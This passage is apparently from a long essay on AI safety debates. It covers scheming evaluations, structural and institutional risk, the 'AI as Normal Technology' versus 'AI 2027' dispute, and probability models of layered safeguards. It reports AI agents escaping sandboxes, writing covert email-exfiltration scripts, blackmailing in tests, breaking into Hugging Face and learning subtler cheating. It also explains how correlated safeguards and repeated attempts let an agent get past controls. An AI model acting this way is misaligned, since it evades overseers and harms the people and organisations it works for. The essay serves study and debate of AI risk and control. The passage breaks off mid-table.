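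Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a problem they call circular analysis. Their first versions of the tests typically produced no forbidden behaviour, so they had to keep changing them until some appeared. If researchers do this with a scenario that includes a threat, stop at the first version that works and then remove the threat, the rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they chose a version that happened to produce the behaviour with the threat in place. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. But they still designed the environments to bring out bad behaviour, and they don't know how well the results apply to ordinary use.

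*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is more vulnerable to this problem. It tested five older models in 400 scenarios. With no special goal or pressure, the models schemed in 22 to 32 per cent of runs. Pressure alone, such as a threat to end the model's contract, added only 2 to 8 percentage points. Giving the models a long-term goal raised the rate to between 74 and 81 per cent in four of the five.

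However, Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given both a goal and a hint, which probably exaggerates the effect of the goal. Some of the goals also come close to instructions to scheme. In one example, an AI auditor at a bank has the goal of gaining lasting access to the bank's systems and making itself hard to replace. Summerfield's objection applies here too, because a model that pursues this goal is doing what it was told.

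### Does the model think it is real?

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at AISI involving one of Anthropic's models, separates two ways a test can mislead. If a model behaves badly because it thinks the websites it attacks are simulated, the test may overestimate how often it would do harm. The test may underestimate this if the model behaves well because it realises its alignment is being tested. In the follow-up tests, most models considered in a majority of runs whether the internet services they reached were simulated. They often contradicted themselves about whether a service was real, so researchers cannot easily sort the runs by what the model believed and compare them.

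Another approach is to tell the model that the situation is real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried this in the blackmail scenario with a specially trained version of the Qwen model. The model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without the statement, and in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 with it, depending on where the statement appeared in the prompt. The statement therefore had no clear effect. But the model had shown little suspicion to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about how models that do suspect a test would respond.

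The blackmail scenario may also be becoming less useful as a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several companies and found no harmful actions in 48 runs. Newer models may be safer, or they may have learned to handle these two well-known scenarios. The sample is also small enough that the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, and a length limit cut off some of the blackmail runs before the model had finished refusing. The paper recommends harder, less widely known scenarios.

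Researchers are therefore trying to build tests out of real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of UK AI Security Institute staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. This helps to show whether a model suspects a test because the environment is artificial or because of the task itself. If the task would look like a test even in real use, the model's suspicion doesn't make the test unrepresentative. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes related methods that replay real sessions and add a test at the end, or have a new model continue a real conversation.

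Replays could also help with the dispute between the critics and alignment researchers. Researchers could run several models on the same company's records, then run them again with stricter permissions or a different goal. This would vary both the model and the choices a real organisation had made, rather than choices an experimenter had invented.

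## Had safety researchers already taken institutions into account?

Many safety researchers think the critics are attacking a stereotype. Casper argued in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that the field relies too much on technical fixes. A reader responded, "who specifically do you imagine that you're arguing against here?" and said that practically every alignment researcher talks about governance and about races between companies. Safety researchers' publications since 2019 largely support the reader. But the critics also care about where the field's money and staff go, and the evidence on that is much poorer.

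### A third kind of risk

In early 2019, people working on AI policy usually divided the risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories tend to cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. The remedies then focus on that step too, for example by punishing the culprit or making the software more reliable.

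They wanted to add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do it quickly and completely. Some historians think this helped to cause the war and make it so large, although others disagree. If the railways did have this effect, they did great harm while working exactly as intended.

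A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but if a country automates its weapons because its rivals have done so, replacing one general with another may change very little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

Structural causes can also lie behind what looks like an ordinary accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that before the Uber crash in Tempe, engineers had turned off emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The NTSB's report, published later that year, gave more technical reasons, namely false alarms and clashing radar frequencies. The report also criticized Uber's safety culture, which fits the general argument,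 but it does not confirm this account of the engineers' motives.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument is very close to the critics' claim about causal selection, and Dafoe was directing a research centre on AI governance at the time. But the word "structural" can also hide human causes, as Rohin Shah, the first author of DeepMind's safety plan, argued in a discussion of David Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" suggests more strongly than "accident" that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong.

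Another participant took Krueger to be worried about negligence, where people do not intend a disaster but could have prevented it with reasonable care. "Negligence" fits a manager who orders a release before testing is complete, whereas "accident" leaves open whether anyone was careless. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that the category of structural risk has vague boundaries if it means risks in which structural causes are especially important.

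### Failure without a villain

A month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow, two-part failure in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He rejected the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity.

The first part is about measurement. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Machine learning is good at finding strategies by trial and error, but only for goals that people can measure fairly quickly. Christiano expects this to strengthen the preference that institutions already have for such goals. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would hide their failures. People could correct these problems for a while by choosing better measures, but eventually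 the system would become too complicated to understand. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer.

In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence. Performing well in training is a good way to gain it, so these systems would score as well as the ones that simply do what people want. They would do useful work until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. Then they would stop cooperating, and Christiano expects frightened people to make things worse.

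This account is far from the stereotype, but Christiano presents both parts as what happens if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Companies, police forces and legislatures appear throughout, but no one in them makes a specific decision that someone else could have made differently. In this respect, the account resembles the parts of *AI 2027* that treat institutions as background. Christiano also says that if AI improved fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotype, with the same problems occurring inside an AI lab.

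Andrew Critch, who also works on existential risk from AI, put more weight on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI is the cause. The main one, the "Production Web", has five steps:

1. Software companies sell programs that can do most of a manager's job.
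2. Firms that do not automate their decisions fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
3. The automated firms trade more and more with each other, until they can run mines, factories and building sites without help from anyone else.
4. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. It is also hard to take them to court, since they supply people with so many cheap goods.
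5. People realise that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then tells versions in which software replaces the engineers before the managers, or the banks automate too and keep up with the firms, and everyone still dies. He calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it hardly matters who carries out each step, and "robust" because it keeps going when someone drops out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one member.

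Critch similarly thinks that aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not stop the Production Web, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which companies compete. He accepts that one can also describe the disaster as the combined work of many agents, which suggests giving every agent a strong preference for human survival. He wants people to do this as well as reduce competitive pressure.

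One could object that the firms in the story are misaligned, since software that served its owners would not use up their oxygen. Critch says that the firms' true objectives are opaque and came out of early training. So the story does not establish that a world of well-aligned systems would end this way. It better explains why sensible managers might hand their companies over to software they did not understand, because those who refused would go out of business.

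The causes are easier to separate in his shortest story, in which two countries each promise to annihilate the other if their detection systems report an attack, and one system malfunctions. The result is the same whether software or a soldier gives the order to retaliate. Either a more reliable detector or less distrust between the countries would make this war less likely.

### From company culture to whole societies

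In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside list organisations as one of four sources of risk, alongside malicious use, races between developers, and rogue AIs. They discuss the Challenger disaster and Perrow's theory of normal accidents, as well as organisations that run dangerous systems with very few disasters, such as air traffic control. In the kind of accident they describe, someone makes a mistake in a system too complex for anyone to foresee the result, and a company with a weak safety culture fails to catch it in time. This can happen without a malicious person or a competitor. Their remedies include internal auditors, outside testers and several layers of defence. Kroll and colleagues discussed much of the same material three years later.

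*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. For example, a government that relies on workers' taxes and on soldiers who might disobey has a reason to keep the public reasonably content. If AI does the work and the fighting, that reason weakens, even if people can still vote. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. For example, companies that no longer need employees could use their wealth to change the law. None of this requires an AI to deceive anyone or seek power.

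These works are good evidence that the field has considered more than rogue AI, but most of them answer a slightly different complaint from the one the critics make. Critch and Kulveit and colleagues describe other ways a catastrophe could happen, whereas the critics also want a fuller explanation of the familiar one, in which a misaligned model escapes. That explanation would include the people who set the deadlines or ignored an alert. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to providing it. They say the risks can combine, but they discuss organisational failures and rogue AIs in separate chapters.

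### Safety researchers who agree with the critics

Casper goes further and accepts much of the critique. He argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe resulted from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares aligned AI to nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy or destroys cities, depending on what its users want. The remaining danger of nuclear war comes from institutions. He wants the field to prioritize stronger government, more transparency and better preparation for disasters. He also notes that it is convenient for AI companies if people fear the AI and not the company.

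The reader who challenged Casper replied that some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, but inventing better precautions is still worthwhile. In the reader's view, some people should develop the precautions while others try to get laboratories to use them. Casper replied that he did not oppose alignment research and only thought companies focused on it more than its usefulness justified.

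A factual disagreement lies behind this. Casper said it was more likely than not that people were already good enough at alignment to be safe. If that is true, moving effort to institutions is an easy choice. The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in counts against his claim, but OpenAI's missing safeguards fit his view that careless institutions are the bigger problem.

Another reader objected to the word "neverending", arguing that AI much smarter than people will change human institutions within a few decades and make most of today's institutional problems obsolete. Casper doubts that AI will become so powerful that ordinary institutions inevitably lose control.

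In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger made the same point as Carlsmith, that most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company that took the risk. He imagined a system that earns its developer a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With a world population of eight billion, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, almost none of which the developer has to pay for. If a million developers each took the same risk independently, the chance of at least one fatal disaster would be about 63 per cent.

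He also describes a "ditch of danger", in which partial progress on alignment could make the world more dangerous for a time because of how companies respond to it. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is not much use, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell while still being untrustworthy. Companies also have an incentive to reduce human supervision. People may need weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI could take milliseconds, so a company that keeps people involved gives up an enormous advantage.

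Krueger wants more technical work that supports governance, and says AI ethics researchers have relevant expertise. But as far as he can tell, "nobody in our community actually really understands that community very well."

The two communities had already tried to talk to each other. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a two-day meeting at Stanford in November 2023, which Seth Lazar helped organise. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said that it has its own forums, forecasts, research and prize competitions, and that shared beliefs have helped it spread information quickly. Valenzuela and Harding add that a group this homogeneous might exclude outsiders.

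Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used one of the field's own mathematical arguments to argue that an AI's objective should include the people it affects. Suppose a factory and a lake each start with five units of water, and a program can move water between them. If it maximises only the factory's output, the lake ends up with nothing. The usual lesson is that someone who cares about both has given the program an incomplete objective. But if one person cares about the factory and another about the lake, the second person is worse off than if nobody had run the program. Leaving people out can therefore harm them, not just deny them a benefit. The formal result assumes that the interests are independent, so it might fail if, say, the factory's workers would move away from a dry lake.

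Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, argues that people use "the alignment problem" for at least six different problems, including preventing a takeover, making a model do its task reliably and making sure that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society. A company can make progress on reliability and call it alignment even if it has done nothing about the other problems. Grietzer thinks treating these as a single problem tends to obscure how markets and bureaucracies shape AI. But he also warns that focusing only on current harms can lead people to overlook technical risks.

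Casper, Krueger and Grietzer all show that the critics are wrong if they mean that nobody in AI safety thinks about institutions. But Casper and Krueger also criticize their own field for still concentrating on technical problems, which gives the critics some support.

### Did they borrow these ideas or rebuild them?

The earliest of these writers mostly did not draw on system safety or science and technology studies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use examples from war and economics, as well as the Tempe crash. They do not mention Leveson or Perrow, though they ask for more social scientists and historians to work on AI. Christiano says that none of his concerns are new, but he does not discuss earlier research on accidents. He mentions "normal accidents" only to distinguish them from the catastrophe he describes, after which powerful systems would still be seeking influence.

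Critch borrowed more, citing Perrow, sociologists' work on how social settings shape behaviour, and studies of organisations that operate dangerous technology safely. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a critic of value alignment who had written *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* with Dobbe and Mintz, helped him develop his account of extinction. Commenting as tkgilbert, Gilbert explained that the idea is to look at the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, before looking at what particular firms do.

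Critch also uses the term "control loop", which is central to Leveson's work, but for almost the opposite purpose. In STAMP, control loops keep a system safe, and accidents happen when they are inadequate. In the Production Web, competition is a control loop that keeps the dangerous process going by driving out any firm that slows down. The two uses are compatible, since a regulator would want to know both what keeps firms automating and what power anyone has to stop them.

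Later work draws on the critics' sources. Casper cites Dobbe as well as Narayanan and Kapoor. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues including Krueger, cites research on technology and society and proposes adapting Leveson's accident model to study AI failures. At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani presented STPA as a way to find hazards in AI systems.

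### Being on the list is not the same as getting the money

The critics can reply that naming a risk is easy, and that money, staff and tests are a better sign of what a field takes seriously. DeepMind's plan, for example, lists structural risks as one of four areas but leaves them out of scope.

The agenda by Curtis and colleagues includes proposals on legal liability, support for whistleblowers and the study of accidents. But they left out some ideas from the original discussions, including creating new public institutions and changing corporate structures, because these did not involve novel research. This is understandable in a research agenda, but it suggests how a field could neglect institutions without anyone deciding to, if the most useful work does not lead to a publication.

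Critch had made a similar complaint in 2021. His impression was that hardly anyone studied both existential risk and processes like the Production Web in technical terms.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks these papers address into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, followed by a lack of monitoring and badly specified systems. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that modify themselves or resist correction. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than work on existential risk.

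None of the eight types is about organisations, but the review's method can't establish that safety researchers neglect them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many studies of robust classifiers. They then excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe algorithms, which would probably exclude most studies of managers or regulators. They also left out online forums and most preprints. Christiano and Critch published on such forums, so the review could easily have missed their work.

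Some research on institutions may also be counted under the eight types. For example, the type about controlling AI systems includes work on whether a system is safe in the wider setting where people use it. The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research covers many technical problems, but it doesn't measure how much attention researchers pay to institutions.

The evidence on funding is even weaker. The reader who challenged Casper guessed that 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, steers people towards governance and outreach about as much as towards technical work. The reader also thought that Open Philanthropy probably funded the two about equally, but admitted not knowing the ratio. The reader's other examples are more solid, but they don't show how the field divides its budget: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has given up technical alignment for governance,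 and METR grew out of an organisation that Christiano founded.

Companies' safety frameworks, in which they promise precautions for dangerous models, show more clearly what the companies measure. The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between 2023 and 2025 mainly tie those precautions to what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The frameworks also set out who inside the company makes certain decisions. But the thresholds for precautions are based on the model and not, for example, on how many safety staff the company has or how often managers overrule them. This supports the critics, although a framework doesn't list everything a company checks.

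Rishi Bommasani presented an index at the Stanford workshop that covers companies more broadly, rating AI developers on 100 indicators, including the labour behind a model, its risks and its effects after release. In 2023, no developer disclosed the effects of its flagship model after release. The index measures only what companies publish, so some may have known more than they disclosed.

Researchers could get a better count by starting with a fixed list of grants and jobs and classifying each by whether it was meant to change a model, a company's procedures or a law. They would have to choose the list carefully because, as Casper's reader pointed out, if "the AI safety community" means people who work on technical alignment, then the community works on technical alignment by definition. Two people should also classify each item independently, since a project like monitoring AI agents could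 belong under both models and procedures.

Even a good count would not show whether the balance was right. If nine-tenths of the money went to work on models, institutions might have been neglected, or the split might be sensible because the technical problem is harder and more expensive. Judging this requires knowing how much safety another million dollars would add in each area. That depends partly on whether well-run institutions could contain a very capable misaligned agent at all.

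## Does a capable misaligned agent need an explanation of its own?

Poor management contributed to the Challenger disaster, Chernobyl and the Tempe crash, and it would probably contribute to an AI catastrophe too. Defenders of the agent-centred account can argue that if organisations fail in every disaster, organisational failure does not explain what would be new about a disaster involving AI. On their view, the difference is that a component would work against its own safeguards. Unlike a cracked dam, a misaligned model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards because it can tell when it is being tested.

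The point about organisations proves less than it seems. Reducing a cause that is present in every disaster might prevent many of them, even if that cause cannot explain how one disaster differs from another. For example, speed plays a part in every car crash, and lower speed limits save lives even though speed cannot explain why one crash happened at a junction and another on a bridge.

The point about safeguards is harder to answer. Engineers often assume that parts fail for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. If one component is looking for a way around them, a company could follow every lesson from past accidents and still be unprotected.

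### Three chances multiplied together

Suppose a company trains a new model. For a catastrophe to happen, the model must have a harmful aim, it must get dangerous access (such as administrator rights over the company's computers), and the safeguards must then fail. The risk is:

risk = P(aim) × P(access | aim) × P(failure | aim and access)

Here P means "the chance of" and the vertical line means "given". All the numbers that follow are invented. If the three chances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the risk is 0.01, or 1 in 100.

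Halving any one of these chances would halve the risk, to 0.005. Better training might reduce the chance of a harmful aim to 0.1, tighter permissions might reduce the chance of access to 0.25, or better monitoring might reduce the chance of failure to 0.05. Since each change would reduce the risk equally, the arithmetic is no reason to call the aim, the access or the monitoring failure the main cause. The company would have to choose between the changes by cost. If it could tighten permissions for $1 million but had no idea how to remove the aim, it should start with permissions.

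The chance of a given failure can depend on both the model and the company. An alarm, for example, may fail because the model disabled it or because staff ignored it.

A more careful company might halve all three chances, which would cut the risk to 1 in 800. But if the company stayed the same and its next model was much better at hacking, the chance of access might rise to 0.9 and the chance of failure to 0.5. The risk would then be 0.09, nine times the original risk.

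Precautions against misuse may also contribute to misalignment. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI was not sure of the cause, but thought the behaviour might have come from training its models to resist prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads).

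### What does a second safeguard add?

Suppose the company adds a second safeguard that also fails one time in 10. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the overall risk falls from 0.01 to 0.001. This is the usual reason for having several layers of defence.

Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model is clever enough to get past every safeguard of this kind, and a 9 in 10 chance that it cannot get past any. Each safeguard on its own still fails one time in 10, but they always fail together, so the chance that both fail is still 0.1 and the overall risk is still 0.01. Adding more safeguards of the same kind would not reduce that risk.

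The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(one fails) × P(the other fails | the first has failed)

The last term is 0.1 if the failures are independent and 1 if the same ability defeats both safeguards. The true value is probably in between. At 0.9, for example, the overall risk is 0.009, so the extra safeguard reduces the risk very little.

Engineers already know that a single cause can defeat several safeguards, as when a flood disables both a pump and its backup. Unlike a flood, an AI agent can search for a weakness that the safeguards share. OpenAI's agents, for example, searched for ways out of their sandboxes. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report was that security controls for preventing, detecting and mitigating threats must be independent of one another.

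An agent can also keep trying. A safeguard that stops 90 per cent of attempts has only about a 12 per cent chance of stopping 20 independent attempts in a row. This assumes that nothing happens after a failed attempt. If every failed attempt set off an alarm and staff always stopped the agent at once, the agent would have only one attempt, with a 10 per cent chance of success. How quickly people respond to a failed attempt can therefore matter as much as how good the safeguard is. This is one reason the 27 June alert at OpenAI was so important.

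These calculations show how the chances combine but do not establish how large the risk is. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about catastrophe. It also argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and it finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition.

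But the argument about safeguards applies to any system that chooses its actions partly by whether they will get past the safeguards, even if the system has no volition. A chess program, for example, can exploit its opponent's mistake without wanting anything.

### The case for treating AI as normal

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, is the best-known argument that an AI catastrophe needs no special explanation. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and because they expect its effects on society to take decades. They also call electricity normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

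Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They see two steps between greater capability and a loss of control. First the systems gain power, and then people cannot direct them. Alignment researchers mostly try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining so much power. In the formula above, they would work mainly on access and safeguards, and less on the aim.

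Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system with a dangerous aim to be stopped early. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. A deceptive system might pass such early trials by behaving well until it had gained power. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem. They think that people can use AI to detect deception, that developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals, and that people can add further defences outside the model.

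Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets and regulators to encourage caution, as they did with self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture and has done well, whereas Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety contributed to these results. But the comparison covers only four companies (the fourth is Tesla), and it may not carry over to AI developers, because a failed test inside a company may be less visible to the public than a crash on the road.

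Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Better measurements could show whether it would hit. The risk of nuclear war is different, they say, because it depends on how the future unfolds, and more observations are unlikely to resolve the uncertainty.

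### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the distinction between speculative and other risks. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. Someone who knew the whole future would give either risk a probability of 0 or 1. The reply is persuasive on this point, because being unsure whether a danger exists is not a reason to act as if it doesn't.

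The AI Futures Project also doubts that companies will be so careful. It describes how an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to slow, cautious adopters such as hospitals, but the AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Here the AI Futures Project comes close to the sociotechnical critique by blaming hasty companies, which critics accuse it of ignoring.

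The main disagreement is about how capable AI will become, and how soon. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting models to do many things that Narayanan and Kapoor rule out. It agrees that controls outside the model are an important part of a safety plan while AI is close to human ability. Such controls give people more time, and a mediocre control system helps humanity survive in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But the project does not expect them to work against much more capable AI.

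### Haven't security engineers planned for adversaries?

System-safety researchers have a good answer to the claim that a hostile component is new. Security engineering has always dealt with people who look for weaknesses, including employees who turn against their employer. Narayanan and Kapoor list several methods that carry over to AI:

- The principle of least privilege gives each user only the access needed for a task.
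- A circuit breaker stops the system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- A fail-safe makes the system default to a safe state when it malfunctions.
- Reversible actions let people undo what a system has done.
- Simpler, more reliable AI systems watch over more capable ones.

STAMP can also describe a hostile component, such as one that falsifies the feedback its controllers receive. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method in this broader way, treating loss of control as something that happens in a structure of people and machines. *Engineering a Safer World*, an online post that applies Leveson's ideas to AI, describes loss of control as a process that unfolds over time, perhaps as a vicious circle, rather than one decisive moment. If that is right, people may have several chances to interrupt it, whereas the formula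 above represents it as a single event.

The reply is that those adversaries were human. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that defences against phishing became effective over decades of dealing with human attackers. The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing will protect you from, and everyone else, for whom a good password is enough.

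Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that defenders can be certain some of their tools, such as spam filters, aren't working against them, that attackers have fewer resources than a state, and that the legal order will survive the attack. The AI Futures Project says that a hostile superintelligence would break all of these assumptions, and that defending against it would be more like counterespionage, where the CIA has to worry that its own staff may be Russian spies however good its computer security is. The project therefore prefers to make sure that AI never becomes an enemy.

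Some familiar protections seem to depend on human nature. A bank may require two employees to open its vault, so that a thief has to find a colleague willing to risk prison. Two copies of one model might agree to the theft at once, and neither can go to prison. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model, and very few held back.

But defenders can also do things to a model that they cannot do to a spy, such as reading its written reasoning, examining its internal activity, running it thousands of times from the same starting point and questioning its copies separately. OpenAI's agents often wrote down that they were breaking the rules. The comparison with Mossad leaves out these advantages. It also understates what Narayanan and Kapoor propose, since limiting an employee's access and watching for suspicious behaviour are used against spies as well as ordinary criminals.

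It is uncertain how long the advantages will last. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If the same happened with deception, reading a model's reasoning would become less useful as the model became more dangerous. Qinghua Lu, who sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told the Hindustan Times that safeguards need to cover "both the AI itself and the system around it" and to remain effective as agents improve.

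### What do the two teams agree on?

In November 2025, members of both teams and the researcher Nicholas Carlini published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They found that they agreed about much more than their essays suggested. They all think that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current path, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests do not detect. They say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also say current systems should not control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on their own.

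This agreement weakens both simple positions in the dispute. *AI 2027* accepts that alignment should not be the last or only defence, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies should plan for a model with harmful aims. A system-safety engineer could plan for such a model without first deciding how likely it is.

They still disagree about highly capable systems. The statement uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with other systems at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that if someone developed and deployed such a system within a decade, the results would not be normal. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that building one would require a long process of learning from real-world use, which would limit the speed of progress. The *AI 2027* team expects strong AGI sooner, with median estimates from 2030 to 2035, and thinks that controls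 other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

This disagreement about capability matters more to the critique than the disagreement about organisations. Better-run organisations could prevent most of the disasters that misaligned models might cause if AI stays near human ability for decades. But if AI moves far beyond human ability in a few years, even the best-run organisations might be unable to contain a model.

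### Did the 2026 incidents change anyone's mind?

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in September 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before many people use it. They also say they did not expect such fast progress in areas like hacking, because they underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be.

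The first of these admissions matters most here, because their argument for calling AI normal relied on institutions behaving sensibly, and OpenAI did not. They conclude that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but they reject the view, common among security experts, that controlling AI agents only requires applying old methods. They want more research on control, tools that make known techniques easier to use, and standards for how AI companies are organised. They expect extra money to do more good if it is spent on control than on alignment.

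Kapoor and Narayanan also say that the incidents support one of their main predictions, that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is true of the incidents people know about, but it is weaker evidence about future systems, because more capable agents may be better at hiding. That is one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that warning shots will be enough.

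Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, read the break-in differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he calls it a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. Both readings can be right, since Alexander explains why the agents tried to get out, while Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they succeeded. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, expresses concern that people confuse reducing the symptoms of misalignment with reducing misalignment itself. In the formula's terms, a company might lower the chance of access but leave the chance of a harmful aim unchanged. That would still reduce the risk, but the benefit would disappear if a later model could get the access anyway.

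Christiano, who in 2019 had rejected the stereotype of an AI that suddenly overpowers humanity, now thinks an out-of-control group of models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He says the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

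Those are large omissions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents also did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. The models kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still shut them down.

Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government action. His estimate is partly about institutions, because companies and governments choose whether to go as fast as possible. He recommends slowing down now, until better security and risk management are in place.

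Narayanan still holds to his longer timescale. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said the changes would take decades because there were so many bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and their effects.

### Four possible worlds

Comparing four imagined worlds helps show whether an AI catastrophe needs a human explanation, a technical one or both. In each world, models are either aligned or misaligned, and institutions are either sound or weak. An "aligned" model tries to do what its operators want. Institutions are "sound" if companies use the best known precautions and can stop a project on inconclusive evidence, and if regulators can check that they do. Defining sound institutions as ones that always contain their models would assume the answer, because no catastrophe could then happen under them.

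The table gives an interpretation of what the arguments on both sides imply.

| World | If AI stays near human ability | If AI far exceeds human ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned models, sound institutions | Ordinary accidents and some misuse | Catastrophe is unlikely, though people still have to agree on what the models are for. |
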